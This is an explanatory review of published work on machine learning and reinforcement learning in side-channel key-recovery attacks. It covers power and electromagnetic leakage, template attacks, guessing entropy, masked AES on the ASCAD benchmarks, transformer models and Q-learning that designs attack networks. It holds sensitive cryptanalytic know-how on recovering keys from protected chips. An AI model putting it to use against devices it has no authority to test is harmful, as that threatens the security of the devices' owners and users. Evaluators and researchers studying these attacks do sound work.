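# Reinforcement learning in side-channel and key-recovery attacks: what the published work shows

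## What a side channel is and how an attack is scored

A side-channel attack recovers a secret, usually a cryptographic key, from the physical behaviour of the device that uses it. The attacker measures a chip's power consumption, electromagnetic field or running time and works back from the measurements to the key, without attacking the mathematics of the cipher. A short chronology of the field in *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (Picek, 2025) includes a case from decades before academics took up the subject, when the British security service MI5 put a microphone near a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy and worked out its rotor positions from the sound. The first academic paper, on timing, came out in 1996, and the first on power consumption in 1999. Template attacks, a statistical method explained below, date from 2002, and attacks with deep learning from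 2016.

Evaluation laboratories mount the same attacks as criminals and spies, because smart cards and other embedded devices must withstand them to get a security certificate. *Strive to Fail* (Rezaeezade, 2026), a dissertation written from the evaluator's side, describes laboratories that work to a fixed budget and timetable, which makes any method that automates part of the job attractive. Machine learning entered the field because it could do this, and reinforcement learning followed from about 2020.

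### Why a sound cipher leaks

The usual target is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects web traffic, payment card readers and much else. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an AES key from the cipher's inputs and outputs. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this security covers only the intended inputs and outputs, and that a chip also has unintended ones.

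Most digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. When a bit inside such a chip changes from 0 to 1 or back, the circuit has to charge or discharge a small capacitance, which takes current. A bit that keeps its value draws far less. The power drawn at a given instant therefore depends on how many bits are changing, which depends on the data in the chip. During encryption, that data depends on the key. The same currents produce an electromagnetic field that a probe can pick up. Running time can also leak the secret. If a program branches or reads memory in a way that depends on the secret, its running time varies with the secret, and an attacker can sometimes measure that over a network. Designers can balance and shield their circuits, but small manufacturing differences between transistors always remain, and Rezaeezade concludes that designers can reduce the leakage but not eliminate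 it.

A trace is one recording of power or field values, taken while the device runs the cipher. It may hold hundreds or thousands of values, most of them unrelated to the key.

### Why attackers take AES one byte at a time

An AES key has at least 128 bits, so trying all keys would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. The structure of the cipher offers a shortcut to anyone who can see inside it. AES handles data in blocks of 16 bytes. It begins by combining each plaintext byte with one key byte through exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that flips a bit of the first wherever the second has a one, and then replaces the result by looking it up in a fixed table, the S-box. The value that leaves the table at that point depends on one byte of plaintext, which the attacker knows, and one byte of key:

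v = S-box(plaintext byte ⊕ key byte)

The key byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can compute v for each one and check which set of predictions best matches the measurements. Sixteen such searches, 4,096 candidates in all, cover a 128-bit key. The S-box is a good target because it is non-linear, so the predictions from a wrong candidate, even one close to the right key byte, bear little relation to the values the chip handled. Later in the cipher, every byte depends on many key bytes at once, so the attacker can no longer search for each key byte separately.

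To compare a prediction with a measurement, the attacker needs a leakage model, which is an assumption about how the data shape the signal. In the Hamming weight model, the signal depends on the number of one-bits in the byte. This fits many microcontrollers because they set all the lines of their internal bus to the same value before they send a byte, so the number of lines that then change equals the number of ones (or zeros) in the byte. The Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between two values, fits better where a register overwrites an old value with a new one, as in dedicated hardware. The identity model does not rely on a bit count and treats each byte value as a separate class.

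A byte can have from 0 to 8 one-bits, so the Hamming weight model has 9 classes, compared with 256 for the identity model. Fewer classes are easier to tell apart in noise, but knowing the class usually reveals less about the byte. The classes also vary widely in size. Of the 256 byte values, 70 have weight 4, but only one has weight 0 and one has weight 8. An attacker who knows the plaintext and learns that the S-box output had weight 4 still has 70 candidates for the key byte, whereas a weight of 0 leaves only one.

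### Profiling on a clone

In a direct attack, the attacker has only the target and looks for a statistical relation, such as a correlation, between its traces and the predictions for each key candidate. A profiling attack adds a second device of the same type, which the attacker controls completely. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs the cipher on this clone with known keys and plaintexts, records traces, and builds a model of how each class appears in them. In the attack phase, the attacker records traces from the target, whose key is unknown, and applies the model. Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) note in *It's Not Just a Phase* that a direct attack on a real product may need millions of traces, while a profiling attack with a good model may need only one.

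All of this depends on the attacker having a clone of the target device. Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, who introduced the method in *Template Attacks*, required an identical device that the attacker could program at will. They conceded that this limits the attack but argued that the condition holds in many cases. Later work usually accepts a similar device. Evaluators deliberately assume this worst case, since a product that survives an attacker with a clone should also survive an attacker without one. The same experiment tends to overestimate what a thief could do with a stolen card.

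The template attack itself is short to state. For each class the attacker computes the average trace m and the covariance matrix C, which records how the noise at one moment goes together with the noise at another. Together they define a multivariate normal distribution, the template. The density of a new trace t with n values under that template is

p(t | m, C) = exp(−½ (t − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (t − m)) / √((2π)ⁿ det C)

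and the class with the highest density is the best guess. Earlier methods had treated noise as a nuisance to average away, whereas Chari and colleagues modelled it. They had good reason to include the covariances. In their study of RC4, an older cipher, they picked 42 moments in the trace and at first treated them as independent, and for keys that differed in only a few bits this version misclassified as many as 35% of the samples.

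A template's covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of values it covers, so attackers don't use whole traces. They first have to find the points of interest, the few moments that carry information about the secret. Remmerswaal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoPOI*, call this choice an essential step that can decide how well the attack performs. Deep learning keeps the two phases but replaces the templates with a neural network, which takes in a trace and outputs a probability for each class. The attacker then largely avoids having to choose points or assume a normal distribution, but has to design the network.

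### From probabilities to a key

One trace seldom settles the matter, so the attacker adds up evidence. Rijsdijk, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hyperparameter Tuning in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, give the standard rule. For a key candidate k and Q traces from the target,

S(k) = log p(1, v₁) + log p(2, v₂) + … + log p(Q, v_Q)

Here vᵢ is the class that trace i would belong to if k were the right key, and p(i, vᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to that class. The attacker computes vᵢ from k and the known plaintext, using the cipher and the leakage model. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but avoids very small numbers. The candidate with the highest S(k) is the attacker's first guess.

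An invented example with four candidates and three traces illustrates the rule. There are four classes, and for each trace, each candidate implies a different class. C is the true key. The middle columns show the probability of the class each candidate implies, and the last three columns show the running score in natural logarithms.

| Candidate | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | S after 1 | S after 2 | S after 3 |
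|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | −3.22 | −4.61 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −3.10 | −6.10 |
| C (true key) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −2.25 | −3.46 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.61 | −3.91 | −4.83 |

After one trace, A is first and C, the true key, is second, which is rank 1 when counting from 0. C moves to rank 0 after the second trace and stays there after the third. Each of its rivals did well on one trace but badly on another, and a single very low probability has a large negative logarithm, which sharply lowers a candidate's total score.

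A different set of traces might have given different ranks, so researchers repeat the attack and average the rank of the true key, which gives the guessing entropy. If a second attack on fresh traces gave ranks of 2, 1 and 0 after one, two and three traces, the guessing entropy over the two attacks would be 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The number of traces to recovery would be three. For a real key byte with 256 candidates, blind guessing gives an average rank of 127.5.

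Papers score attacks differently, which matters when comparing their results. Standaert, Malkin and Yung set out the measure for this field in *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks*. They count ranks from 1, so success is a guessing entropy of 1, whereas Remmerswaal and colleagues count from 0. Some papers instead report the success rate, the share of attacks in which the true key ranks first. An attack can do damage even when the true key ranks well below first. If it leaves four candidates for each of 16 bytes, about four billion keys remain, and a computer can try them all. Standaert and colleagues also caution that when an attack does not find the key, the device may be well protected or the attacker may be weak, and guessing entropy alone does not distinguish the two.

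### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy, a common measure in machine learning, is the share of traces for which the model gives the correct class the highest probability. In the example above, the most probable class on each of the three traces belonged to a candidate other than C, so the accuracy was 0%, yet the attack found the key. This is possible because the score uses every probability, not just the highest, and adds them up over traces that share one key. If the model keeps ranking the correct class a close second, the attack will eventually find the key.

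Accuracy can also overstate what a classifier has learned. Under the Hamming weight model, a classifier that always answers "4" is right in 70 cases out of 256, about 27%, without using the trace. In *The Curse of Class Imbalance and Conflicting Metrics with Machine Learning*, Picek, Heuser and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 10,000 traces from a smart card that inserts random delays. It put all 25,000 test traces into class 4, which gave an accuracy of 27.26% and no information about the key. On an easier data set, two of their classifiers had accuracies within 1% of each other, but their guessing entropy results differed by more than a factor of two.

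The rare classes explain much of this, because they narrow down the key most, yet a model trained for accuracy loses little by ignoring them. When Picek and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rare classes to the training data for the card with random delays, one classifier needed 1,600 traces instead of 13,500 to bring the guessing entropy down to 10. Very high accuracy still means a fast attack, but nobody reaches it on noisy devices, and Karayalçin and colleagues note that models which recover keys may classify single traces only marginally better than chance. Any learning system trained to maximize accuracy, including a reinforcement learner that receives it as a reward, may therefore be optimizing for the wrong measure.

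### Masking and hiding

Masking, one of two broad families of countermeasure available to device makers, splits each sensitive value into random shares. In the simplest version, the chip draws a fresh random byte m, computes y = x ⊕ m, and from then on works with y and m but never with x. The shares y and m are each uniformly random on their own, so the power the chip draws while handling either one is unrelated to x. An attacker has to combine two moments of the trace, which are often far apart. Gammell and colleagues call this second-order leakage. It defeats the simplest way of choosing points of interest, which is to test each moment separately and keep those related to the secret, because under perfect masking no single moment passes the test.

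Hiding leaves the value whole but makes its signal harder to detect. A designer can add noise, flatten the power consumption, or insert random delays so that the same operation falls at different places in different traces. On the card with random delays, Picek and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 0.056. On another software implementation, with its masking switched off for analysis, the maximum was 5.86. Because the implementations differ, the delays may not account for the whole gap, but the two figures give an idea of the range of signal-to-noise ratios that attacks have to handle.

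Both families raise the number of traces an attacker needs, but they also use computing time or chip area that small devices can hardly spare. Deciding how much protection to add, and where in the chip to put it, is a separate design problem.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The aim of training is to find a policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, that collects as much reward as possible. An episode is one complete try. If the task is to design a neural network for a profiling attack, for example, an action may add one layer, an episode ends when the network is complete, and the reward depends on how well the trained network ranks the true key.

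Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(S, A) of the total reward to expect from taking action A in state S and acting as well as possible afterwards. In its basic form the estimates sit in a table. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The bracket is the difference between the new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With an old estimate of 0.5, no immediate reward, a best next value of 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the entry rises to 0.54. Over many episodes, these updates raise the values of early choices that led to a reward at the end. The agent must also try actions that look inferior,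 so with some probability it picks an action at random. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the values instead, and the method is called a deep Q-network.

Actor-critic methods adjust the policy directly. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network that gives a probability for each action, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Training the actor alone is erratic, because the reward of an episode depends on much besides the action in question. The critic reduces this problem by estimating V(s), the average reward expected from state s. The actor is then trained on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action was than the average one in that state. An action that earns 0.6 where the average is 0.7 becomes less likely, although 0.6 may be a good result in another state.

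Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method with a brake. A large update based on a few lucky episodes can ruin a policy that had been working, and an agent with a ruined policy then gathers bad experience to learn from. As Remmerswaal and colleagues explain it, PPO takes the ratio r between the probability of an action under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

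min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" cuts r off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, say, a good action earns the new policy no further credit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a bad one none once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. Changes in the wrong direction still count in full. The policy thus has little to gain from a big jump and moves in small steps.

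Supervised learning, by contrast, needs labeled examples. Profiling attacks supply plenty of them, because the attacker knows the clone's key and can compute the correct class for every trace. An attacker with a clone therefore has little need for reinforcement learning to classify traces. Other parts of the attack have no such labels. For example, nobody can label the best network for a given chip, but anyone can train a candidate network and count how many traces it needs to recover the key. Rijsdijk and colleagues say the advantage of reinforcement learning is that one can define a reward without knowing the correct action.

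Published work uses reinforcement learning for three purposes. The largest group of papers on power traces uses it to prepare the analysis. Rijsdijk and colleagues use an agent to design the neural network, Remmerswaal and colleagues use one to select points of interest for a template attack, and *SCARL* (Ramezanpour, Ampadu and Diehl, 2020) uses one to sort traces into two groups when there is no clone device and therefore no labels. In all three, a conventional statistical score still ranks the key candidates. A second group of papers uses the agent to search for the attack itself, mainly in cache timing, where it chooses memory accesses and is rewarded for inferring what another program did. In the remaining work, the agent chooses countermeasures, with a reward that weighs their protection against their overhead.

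## Supervised deep learning on public trace collections

Neural networks trained on labeled traces recovered keys from masked chips before anyone applied reinforcement learning to the problem, and their results are the baseline for judging a reinforcement learning agent. Rijsdijk and colleagues credit Maghrebi and colleagues with introducing convolutional networks into profiling attacks in 2016. A convolutional network slides short filters along the trace, each responding to a particular local shape. Pooling layers then shorten the result by averaging neighboring values or keeping the largest, and fully connected layers turn the shortened output into a probability for each class. A multilayer perceptron, the other common design, has only fully connected layers.

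A convolutional filter detects a pattern wherever it occurs in the trace, so convolutional networks are a natural choice against chips that shift their operations in time. Cagli and colleagues used them against such chips in 2017 and also trained on artificially altered copies of the traces (data augmentation) so that the network would learn to tolerate the shifts.

### ASCAD and CHES CTF

Researchers needed common data to compare networks. *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis and Introduction to ASCAD* (Prouff, Strullu and colleagues, 2018) provided ASCAD, an open collection of measurements, along with the source code of the measured program. Later papers often cite the collection under Ryad Benadjila's name because the 2020 journal version lists him first. ASCAD has since become the field's main benchmark.

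The ASCAD traces record the electromagnetic field of an 8-bit microcontroller during the first round of a masked AES-128 encryption. The fixed-key set has 50,000 profiling traces and 10,000 attack traces, all with the same key. The random-key set has 200,000 profiling traces with changing keys and 100,000 attack traces. The masks of the first two key bytes are always zero, which leaves those bytes unprotected, so most papers attack the third. The profiling and attack traces come from the same chip, so they don't test the change of device that a real attacker faces.

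The second common benchmark, CHES CTF, comes from a 2018 contest named after the main conference on cryptographic hardware. It contains power traces of a masked AES on a 32-bit microcontroller. Rijsdijk and colleagues used 45,000 traces with one key for profiling and 5,000 traces with a different key for validation and attack. The organisers did not release the masks or the source code.

With ASCAD available, some researchers tried to make the networks smaller. Zaid and colleagues proposed the first method for choosing the layer sizes of a convolutional network for this task. Rijsdijk and colleagues report that Zaid's network for the fixed-key set has 16,960 trainable parameters and needs 191 attack traces to bring the guessing entropy to zero. Wouters and colleagues removed the first convolutional layer from that network, so that it starts with average pooling. Their version has 6,436 parameters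 and needs about 200 traces.

### What the window concedes

Both of those networks worked on a small part of each trace. Most papers use versions of the two datasets that keep less than 1% of each full trace. The fixed-key version has 700 of the original 100,000 samples, and the random-key version has 1,400 of 250,000.

The ASCAD window was chosen using the masks. The signal-to-noise ratio was calculated at each moment for two shares, the random mask and the masked S-box output, and the window contains some of the highest peaks of both. This calculation requires knowing the mask used in every trace. An attacker with a clone can usually choose its key but may be unable to read its random numbers. Starting from the window therefore removes much of the search for the two shares. *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (Perin, Wu and Picek, 2022)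 concludes that earlier attacks on these windows can't be considered free of point-of-interest selection, although researchers often promote deep learning as a way to skip that step.

Perin and colleagues also tested the full-length ASCAD traces instead of the window, only averaging neighbouring samples in overlapping groups of 10 to 80 to make the input manageable. For each setting, they trained 500 randomly chosen networks with at most eight hidden layers. The best networks recovered the third key byte from a single attack trace on both the fixed-key and the random-key set. A perceptron with one hidden layer needed eight traces on the random-key set. When the same kind of search was limited to the 1,400-sample window, the best convolutional network needed 78 traces.

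With the window, the attacker thus knows where the leakage is but seems to lose much of it. Averaging may also have helped, because it reduces noise. Either way, trace counts from the window and from the full recording measure performance on different tasks, so an agent that uses the window should be compared with other methods that also use it.

The full-length attack also tolerated some misalignment. When Perin and colleagues shifted every trace in the random-key set by up to 50 samples in either direction, their best convolutional network still recovered the byte, using 25 traces with data augmentation and 76 without it.

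### Two studies from 2025

*Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (Poudel and Rahimi, August 2025) compared older and newer classifiers on the two standard windows. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The table gives the approximate number of attack traces needed for the third key byte to reach rank 0.

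| Model | Fixed key | Random keys | Training time, fixed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all samples | 492 | 750 | 9 seconds |
| Random forest, 100 best samples | 200 | 470 | 5 seconds |
| Support vector machine, 100 best samples | 320 | 320 | 56 minutes |
| Convolutional network | 65 | not recovered | 2.6 hours |
| ResNet | 110 | 30 | 1.6 hours |

The convolutional network classified only 0.81% of the fixed-key test traces correctly, compared with 0.39% for guessing, but it needed just 65 traces to find the key byte. The forest did much better with fewer samples. With all 700 samples, it found the key within 1,000 traces in only five of ten trials, and the 492 in the table is the average of those five.

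Poudel and Rahimi attribute the ResNet's success on random keys to its shortcuts, but their experiment doesn't isolate the shortcuts' effect, because the ResNet also had twice as many convolutional layers as the plain network. Perin and colleagues had already found plain convolutional networks that recovered the key from the same 1,400-sample window, so the plain network probably failed because of its particular design and training. The difference between the two trace counts for the fixed key is also smaller than it looks, since Poudel and Rahimi describe no averaging over repeated attacks. They present their result as a warning about AES without countermeasures and leave masked versions to future work. But the ASCAD program is masked, which makes the result stronger than they claim.

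The other study, from December 2025, attacked SNOW-V, a cipher proposed for 5G networks, rather than AES. Deepak, Balout and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Power Side-Channel Attack on SNOW-V*, recorded 100,000 power traces from an unprotected implementation on a microcontroller and trained two classifiers to infer part of the secret state. One was linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of samples that best separate the classes, and the other was a network with three hidden layers. They report that the network needed 8 traces to recover eight bits of the key and the linear method needed 12, compared with 50 for an earlier attack that combined correlation with a linear classifier.

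Deepak and colleagues calculated these counts from a formula rather than from repeated attacks. They measured how often each classifier was right on a single trace, about 80% for the network and 57% for the linear method, and calculated how many traces a majority vote would need to be right 99.99% of the time. This calculation is reliable only if the errors on different traces are independent. The network's accuracy also depended on compressing the traces before training with principal component analysis, which replaces the samples with a smaller number of combinations that keep most of the variation. Without that step, the network got at most 6% of the eight-bit values right, and none with some activation functions. The researchers credit the network with finding features without manual selection, but their own comparison suggests that it needed substantial preprocessing.

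### One architecture for several targets

Each of these networks was built for one target. An engineer checking a new chip design would have to start again, usually with a specialist. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at Google to remove that need with a single architecture, GPAM, which takes traces straight from the oscilloscope.

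GPAM is based on the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its attention mechanism relates every part of the input to every other part, however distant, which suits it to masked traces. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length, and some of the traces have more than 16 million samples. GPAM therefore cuts each trace into patches of up to about 4,000 samples and treats each patch as one unit. It also learns to predict the masks and other intermediate values, and uses these predictions to help predict the key byte.

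The main test was ECDSA, a widely used digital signature scheme. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and an attacker who learns a few bits of that number for enough signatures can calculate the private key with a known mathematical technique. Bursztein and colleagues wrote four research implementations with increasing protection. GPAM identified the first byte of the secret number in 100% of traces from the unmasked version, 79% and 66% from two versions with different kinds of masking, and 9% from a version that combined both, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. The team recovered the private key from all three masked versions, using roughly 7,800 signatures for each. The attack traces came from a different chip than the training traces, which makes this a stricter test than ASCAD.

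However, the masks were available during training. When the team trained GPAM on key bytes alone, against the simpler masking by addition, its accuracy stayed at or barely above chance. With the masks as additional training targets, it exceeded 79% on six of the seven bytes tested. The method therefore suits a manufacturer testing its own chip much better than an outside attacker, who would normally lack the mask labels. In a test without them, GPAM failed completely against masking by addition but still reached 23% against the other kind, whose random mask was half as long.

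GPAM's results on AES were mixed. Bursztein and colleagues tried it on ASCADv2, a later collection in which the chip also shuffles the order of its operations. GPAM needed about 80 traces. An earlier attack needed 60, but it relied on experts to select 15,000 of each trace's million samples. On two data sets from a 2023 contest for protected AES hardware, GPAM found leakage but not the key. The contest's goal was to bring the number of remaining keys below 2⁶⁸, and GPAM left an estimated 2⁷⁰ to 2⁹⁰ on one data set and about 2⁹⁰ on the other.

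*A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (Gammell and Roy, August 2026) presents a simpler successor that keeps the standard transformer and changes only its input and output layers. One network takes the uncropped trace as input and predicts all 16 S-box outputs together. On ASCAD, it needed an average of 1.011 attack traces per protected byte for the fixed key and 1.001 for random keys. Its accuracy on the third byte of the random-key set was 99.97%, compared with 95.94% for GPAM. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card.

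This leaves very little room for improvement on the full ASCAD traces. The network for the fixed-key set has about 26 million parameters, roughly 4,000 times as many as the network by Wouters and colleagues, although its input is also 143 times as long. Gammell and Roy caution that they did not match the computing time or tuning effort of earlier work, so their figures don't prove that the design itself is better. They tested only AES with the simplest level of masking.

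### What the networks learn

An evaluator whose network recovers a key knows that the chip leaks, but not where or how. Karayalçin and colleagues looked inside trained perceptrons to find out, without using the masks. On masked traces, a network trains for many rounds without learning anything that carries over to new traces, and then its performance suddenly jumps. The researchers examined the networks just after each jump.

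On CHES CTF there were two jumps. After the first, which began around the 15th pass through the training data, the network could tell S-box outputs with many one-bits from those with few. After the second, between passes 70 and 85, it could also tell odd Hamming weights from even ones. Both abilities follow from the way masking works, if the network can estimate the Hamming weight (HW) of each share. For a secret x with shares y and m, where x = y ⊕ m,

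HW(x) = HW(y) + HW(m) − 2 · HW(y AND m)

The last term is always even, so the two weights together determine whether HW(x) is odd or even. For example, if y has five one-bits and m has four, x must have one, three, five or seven. HW(x) is high when one share is nearly all ones and the other nearly all zeros, and low when both are nearly all ones or both are nearly all zeros.

The network's internal signals matched this account. Karayalçin and colleagues plotted the two directions in which its first layer varied most and saw a grid with about nine steps each way, one for each possible weight of a share. When they held one direction at an extreme value, as if that share had weight zero, the output followed the weight of the other share. This let them estimate the masks and locate when each share leaked. A third collection, ESHARD, showed only the first of the two jumps, with the same structure.

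ASCAD was harder to interpret. The network relied mainly on the two lowest bits of the S-box input and, somewhat later in training, on those of the S-box output. Altering the network's internal signals changed its output as expected but did not recover the masks accurately. The technique also needs a network that already recovers the key and someone who can spot the pattern in the plots. When it works, an evaluator can tell the designer where to make a repair, rather than only reporting a pass or fail.

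Automated searches for networks usually save time by training each candidate briefly, so they may reject a good network during the long flat stretch before a jump, shortly before it starts to learn. Bursztein and colleagues saw the same order of events in GPAM, which learned to predict the key byte only after its mask predictions had become accurate.

### Choices made by hand

The number of traces an attack needs depends on how the network is set up as well as on the chip. Poudel and Rahimi's convolutional network needed 65 traces to recover the key when they updated it after every 100 training examples, 90 when they updated it after every 64, and almost 180 after every 200. With three convolutional blocks instead of four, it didn't recover the key.

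A network design that works for one key byte may also fail for others. Perin and colleagues retrained the convolutional network that had recovered the third byte of the fixed key from one trace, this time for each of the other bytes. For ten of the 16 key bytes, 3,000 traces were not enough. Their best perceptron, retrained the same way, recovered every byte with at most 20 traces. On another public collection, DPAv4.2, their best network using the full recording of the first round needed 400 traces, whereas a much larger network that other researchers had tuned for that data needed eight.

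There are too many possible network configurations to try them all. Perin and colleagues allowed a range of values for settings such as the number of layers, their width and the learning rate, which gave almost six million combinations for a perceptron and more than a billion for a convolutional network. A random search of 500 perceptrons covers fewer than one combination in ten thousand, yet one such search took 33 hours on one graphics card for the fixed-key set, and another took two and a half days on four cards for the random-key set. GPAM has only eight settings to adjust for a new target, but Bursztein and colleagues needed an extensive search to narrow them down to eight, and tuning GPAM for ASCADv2 still took 29 days of computing time, spread over several cards.

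Early papers often said little about how they tuned their networks. According to Rijsdijk and colleagues, Maghrebi's team used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new designs from the best earlier ones, but left the details unclear, and Cagli's team did not discuss tuning. Others tested a list of values by hand or drew them at random. Rijsdijk and colleagues object that both methods depend on luck and the designer's experience. Wu and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier results which settings are worth trying next. Their network needed 155 traces on the fixed-key window, fewer than the networks of Zaid or Wouters, but had 3.5 million parameters. Rijsdijk and colleagues wanted networks that were both strong and small, so they had a Q-learning agent choose the layers.

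## Q-learning that designs the attack network

The agent in this system assembles a convolutional network layer by layer and takes no traces as input. Ordinary supervised training then fits the network to labeled traces, and the agent receives a reward that depends on how well the trained network ranks the true key. Baker and colleagues had built a program of this kind, MetaQNN, to design image classifiers. *Reinforcement Learning for Profiled Side-Channel Analysis* (Rijsdijk, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted MetaQNN to side channels, and Rijsdijk and colleagues published the experiments the following year.

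Rijsdijk and colleagues adapted MetaQNN from images to side-channel traces by writing a new reward and narrowing the range of networks it could build. MetaQNN's original reward is accuracy, which predicts key recovery poorly, and exploring every kind of network it can build would have taken an enormous amount of computing time.

### One layer at a time

An episode starts with an empty network. The state consists of the layer the agent has just added, its position in the network, and the trace's length after the layers so far have shortened it. Each action adds a layer from a fixed menu. After a convolutional layer, the agent can add a normalisation layer, which rescales the values to make training smoother, and then a pooling layer. From there it can start another convolutional block or move on to at most three fully connected layers. A network can have up to 14 layers.

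These rules copy the general shape of networks that side-channel researchers had already found to work, so the agent's options reflect a good deal of human knowledge before it learns anything. The agent can still choose from 49 versions of a convolutional layer and 49 of a pooling layer, which allows up to 2,401 versions of one block and almost six million pairs of blocks.

The search gives a reward only for a finished network, and the Q-learning updates pass that reward back to the earlier design choices. The learning rate shrinks over the search, so early results change the estimates more than later ones do. In theory, a schedule like this eventually leads to the best policy, but a search of a few thousand networks may end well before that.

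At first the agent picks every layer at random. Rijsdijk and colleagues then lower the share of random choices in steps, from 100% to 10%, so the agent relies more and more on its estimates. By the end it has built about 2,700 different networks.

### The reward

The published reward combines four measures of the trained network:

R = (t′ + GE′₁₀ + 0.5 · GE′₅₀ + 0.5 · a) / 3

The term t′ is the share of the available attack traces that the network did not need. If t_max traces are available and the guessing entropy reaches zero after t of them, t′ = (t_max − t) / t_max. A network that never gets there scores 0. GE′₁₀ depends on the guessing entropy after 10% of the traces:

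GE′₁₀ = (128 − GE₁₀) / 128

Guessing entropy is capped at 128, roughly the result of blind guessing. GE′₅₀ is the same quantity after half the traces, and a is the accuracy on validation traces. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and so does R.

Take an invented network that needs 250 of 1,000 traces. Its guessing entropy is 32 after 100 traces and 0 after 500, and its accuracy is 0.02. Then t′ = 0.75, GE′₁₀ = 96/128 = 0.75 and GE′₅₀ = 1, so

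R = (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.67

The accuracy hardly matters here. A network with an accuracy close to zero can't score above about 0.83, however few traces it needs.

A second hypothetical network never recovers the key, but it lowers the guessing entropy to 96 after 100 traces and 64 after 500. With an accuracy of 0.01, its reward is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.005) / 3, or about 0.17. The two guessing entropy terms are there to give this partial credit. Most networks fail, and an agent that got no reward for near misses would have little to learn from.

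Rijsdijk and colleagues tested each reward term by running the search with that term alone, on the fixed-key ASCAD traces with Hamming weight labels. Accuracy barely separated good networks from bad ones. With t′, so few networks earned any reward that the agent struggled to learn. GE′₁₀ did separate the networks, but the agent's choices became no better than random. With GE′₅₀ the agent improved, but many networks reached the maximum reward, so the agent could not distinguish good networks from the best ones. The researchers chose the weights in the combined formula through months of experiments and don't claim that they are optimal. The resources reported for a search don't include this preparatory work.

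A second version of the reward also favors small networks, which train faster and may be easier to understand. It adds a term p′ = (p_max − p) / p_max, where p is the number of trainable parameters and p_max is a limit set in advance, and divides the total by 4 instead of 3. Above the limit, p′ is 0. If the limit is 20,000 and the first invented network has 5,000 parameters, p′ is 0.75 and the reward is 2.76 / 4 = 0.69. If the network had 20,000 parameters or more and the same attack results, the reward would be 0.50.

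In this version, a network with 1,000 parameters that has learned nothing still earns a reward of about 0.24 for its size, whereas the second invented network, if it were over the limit, would earn 0.13 for real progress towards the key. The average reward can therefore rise because the agent has learned to build small networks, even if their attacks have not improved.

### What four days of searching found

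Each search took 97 to 108 hours on two graphics cards. The table gives the number of attack traces the best network needed, with its number of parameters in brackets. The figures for Bayesian optimisation come from an early version of *I Choose You* (Wu, Perin and Picek, 2022). The last column shows the network by Zaid and colleagues where a comparable one exists, and otherwise an ensemble by Perin, Chmielewski and Picek, which combines the predictions of several networks. For the misaligned set, the creators of ASCAD shifted the fixed-key traces by up to 50 samples.

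| Traces and leakage model | Q-learning | Q-learning, small networks | Bayesian optimisation | Other earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAD fixed key, Hamming weight | 1,246 (8,480) | 906 (5,566) | 965 (1,336,753) | 1,346 (14,235) |
| ASCAD fixed key, identity | 202 (79,439) | 242 (1,282) | 155 (3,510,424) | 191 (16,960) |
| ASCAD random keys, Hamming weight | 911 (15,241) | 1,264 (9,093) | 496 (1,314,009) | 470 (ensemble) |
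| ASCAD random keys, identity | 490 (70,492) | 1,018 (3,298) | 1,568 (2,076,744) | 105 (ensemble) |
| CHES CTF, Hamming weight | 122 (33,788) | 349 (6,395) | 618 (2,418,085) | 310 (ensemble) |
| ASCAD misaligned, Hamming weight | 1,592 (516,361) | over 2,000 (9,433) | – | over 2,000 (82,879) |
| ASCAD misaligned, identity | 443 (41,321) | 313 (2,100) | – | 244 (87,279) |

The clearest success is on the CHES CTF data set, where the agent's network needed well under half the traces of the best earlier attack. The network is simple, with one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and three small fully connected layers. Rijsdijk and colleagues write that even their small-network version beat earlier work there, but it needed 349 traces, more than the ensemble's 310. They found no good network for CHES CTF with identity labels.

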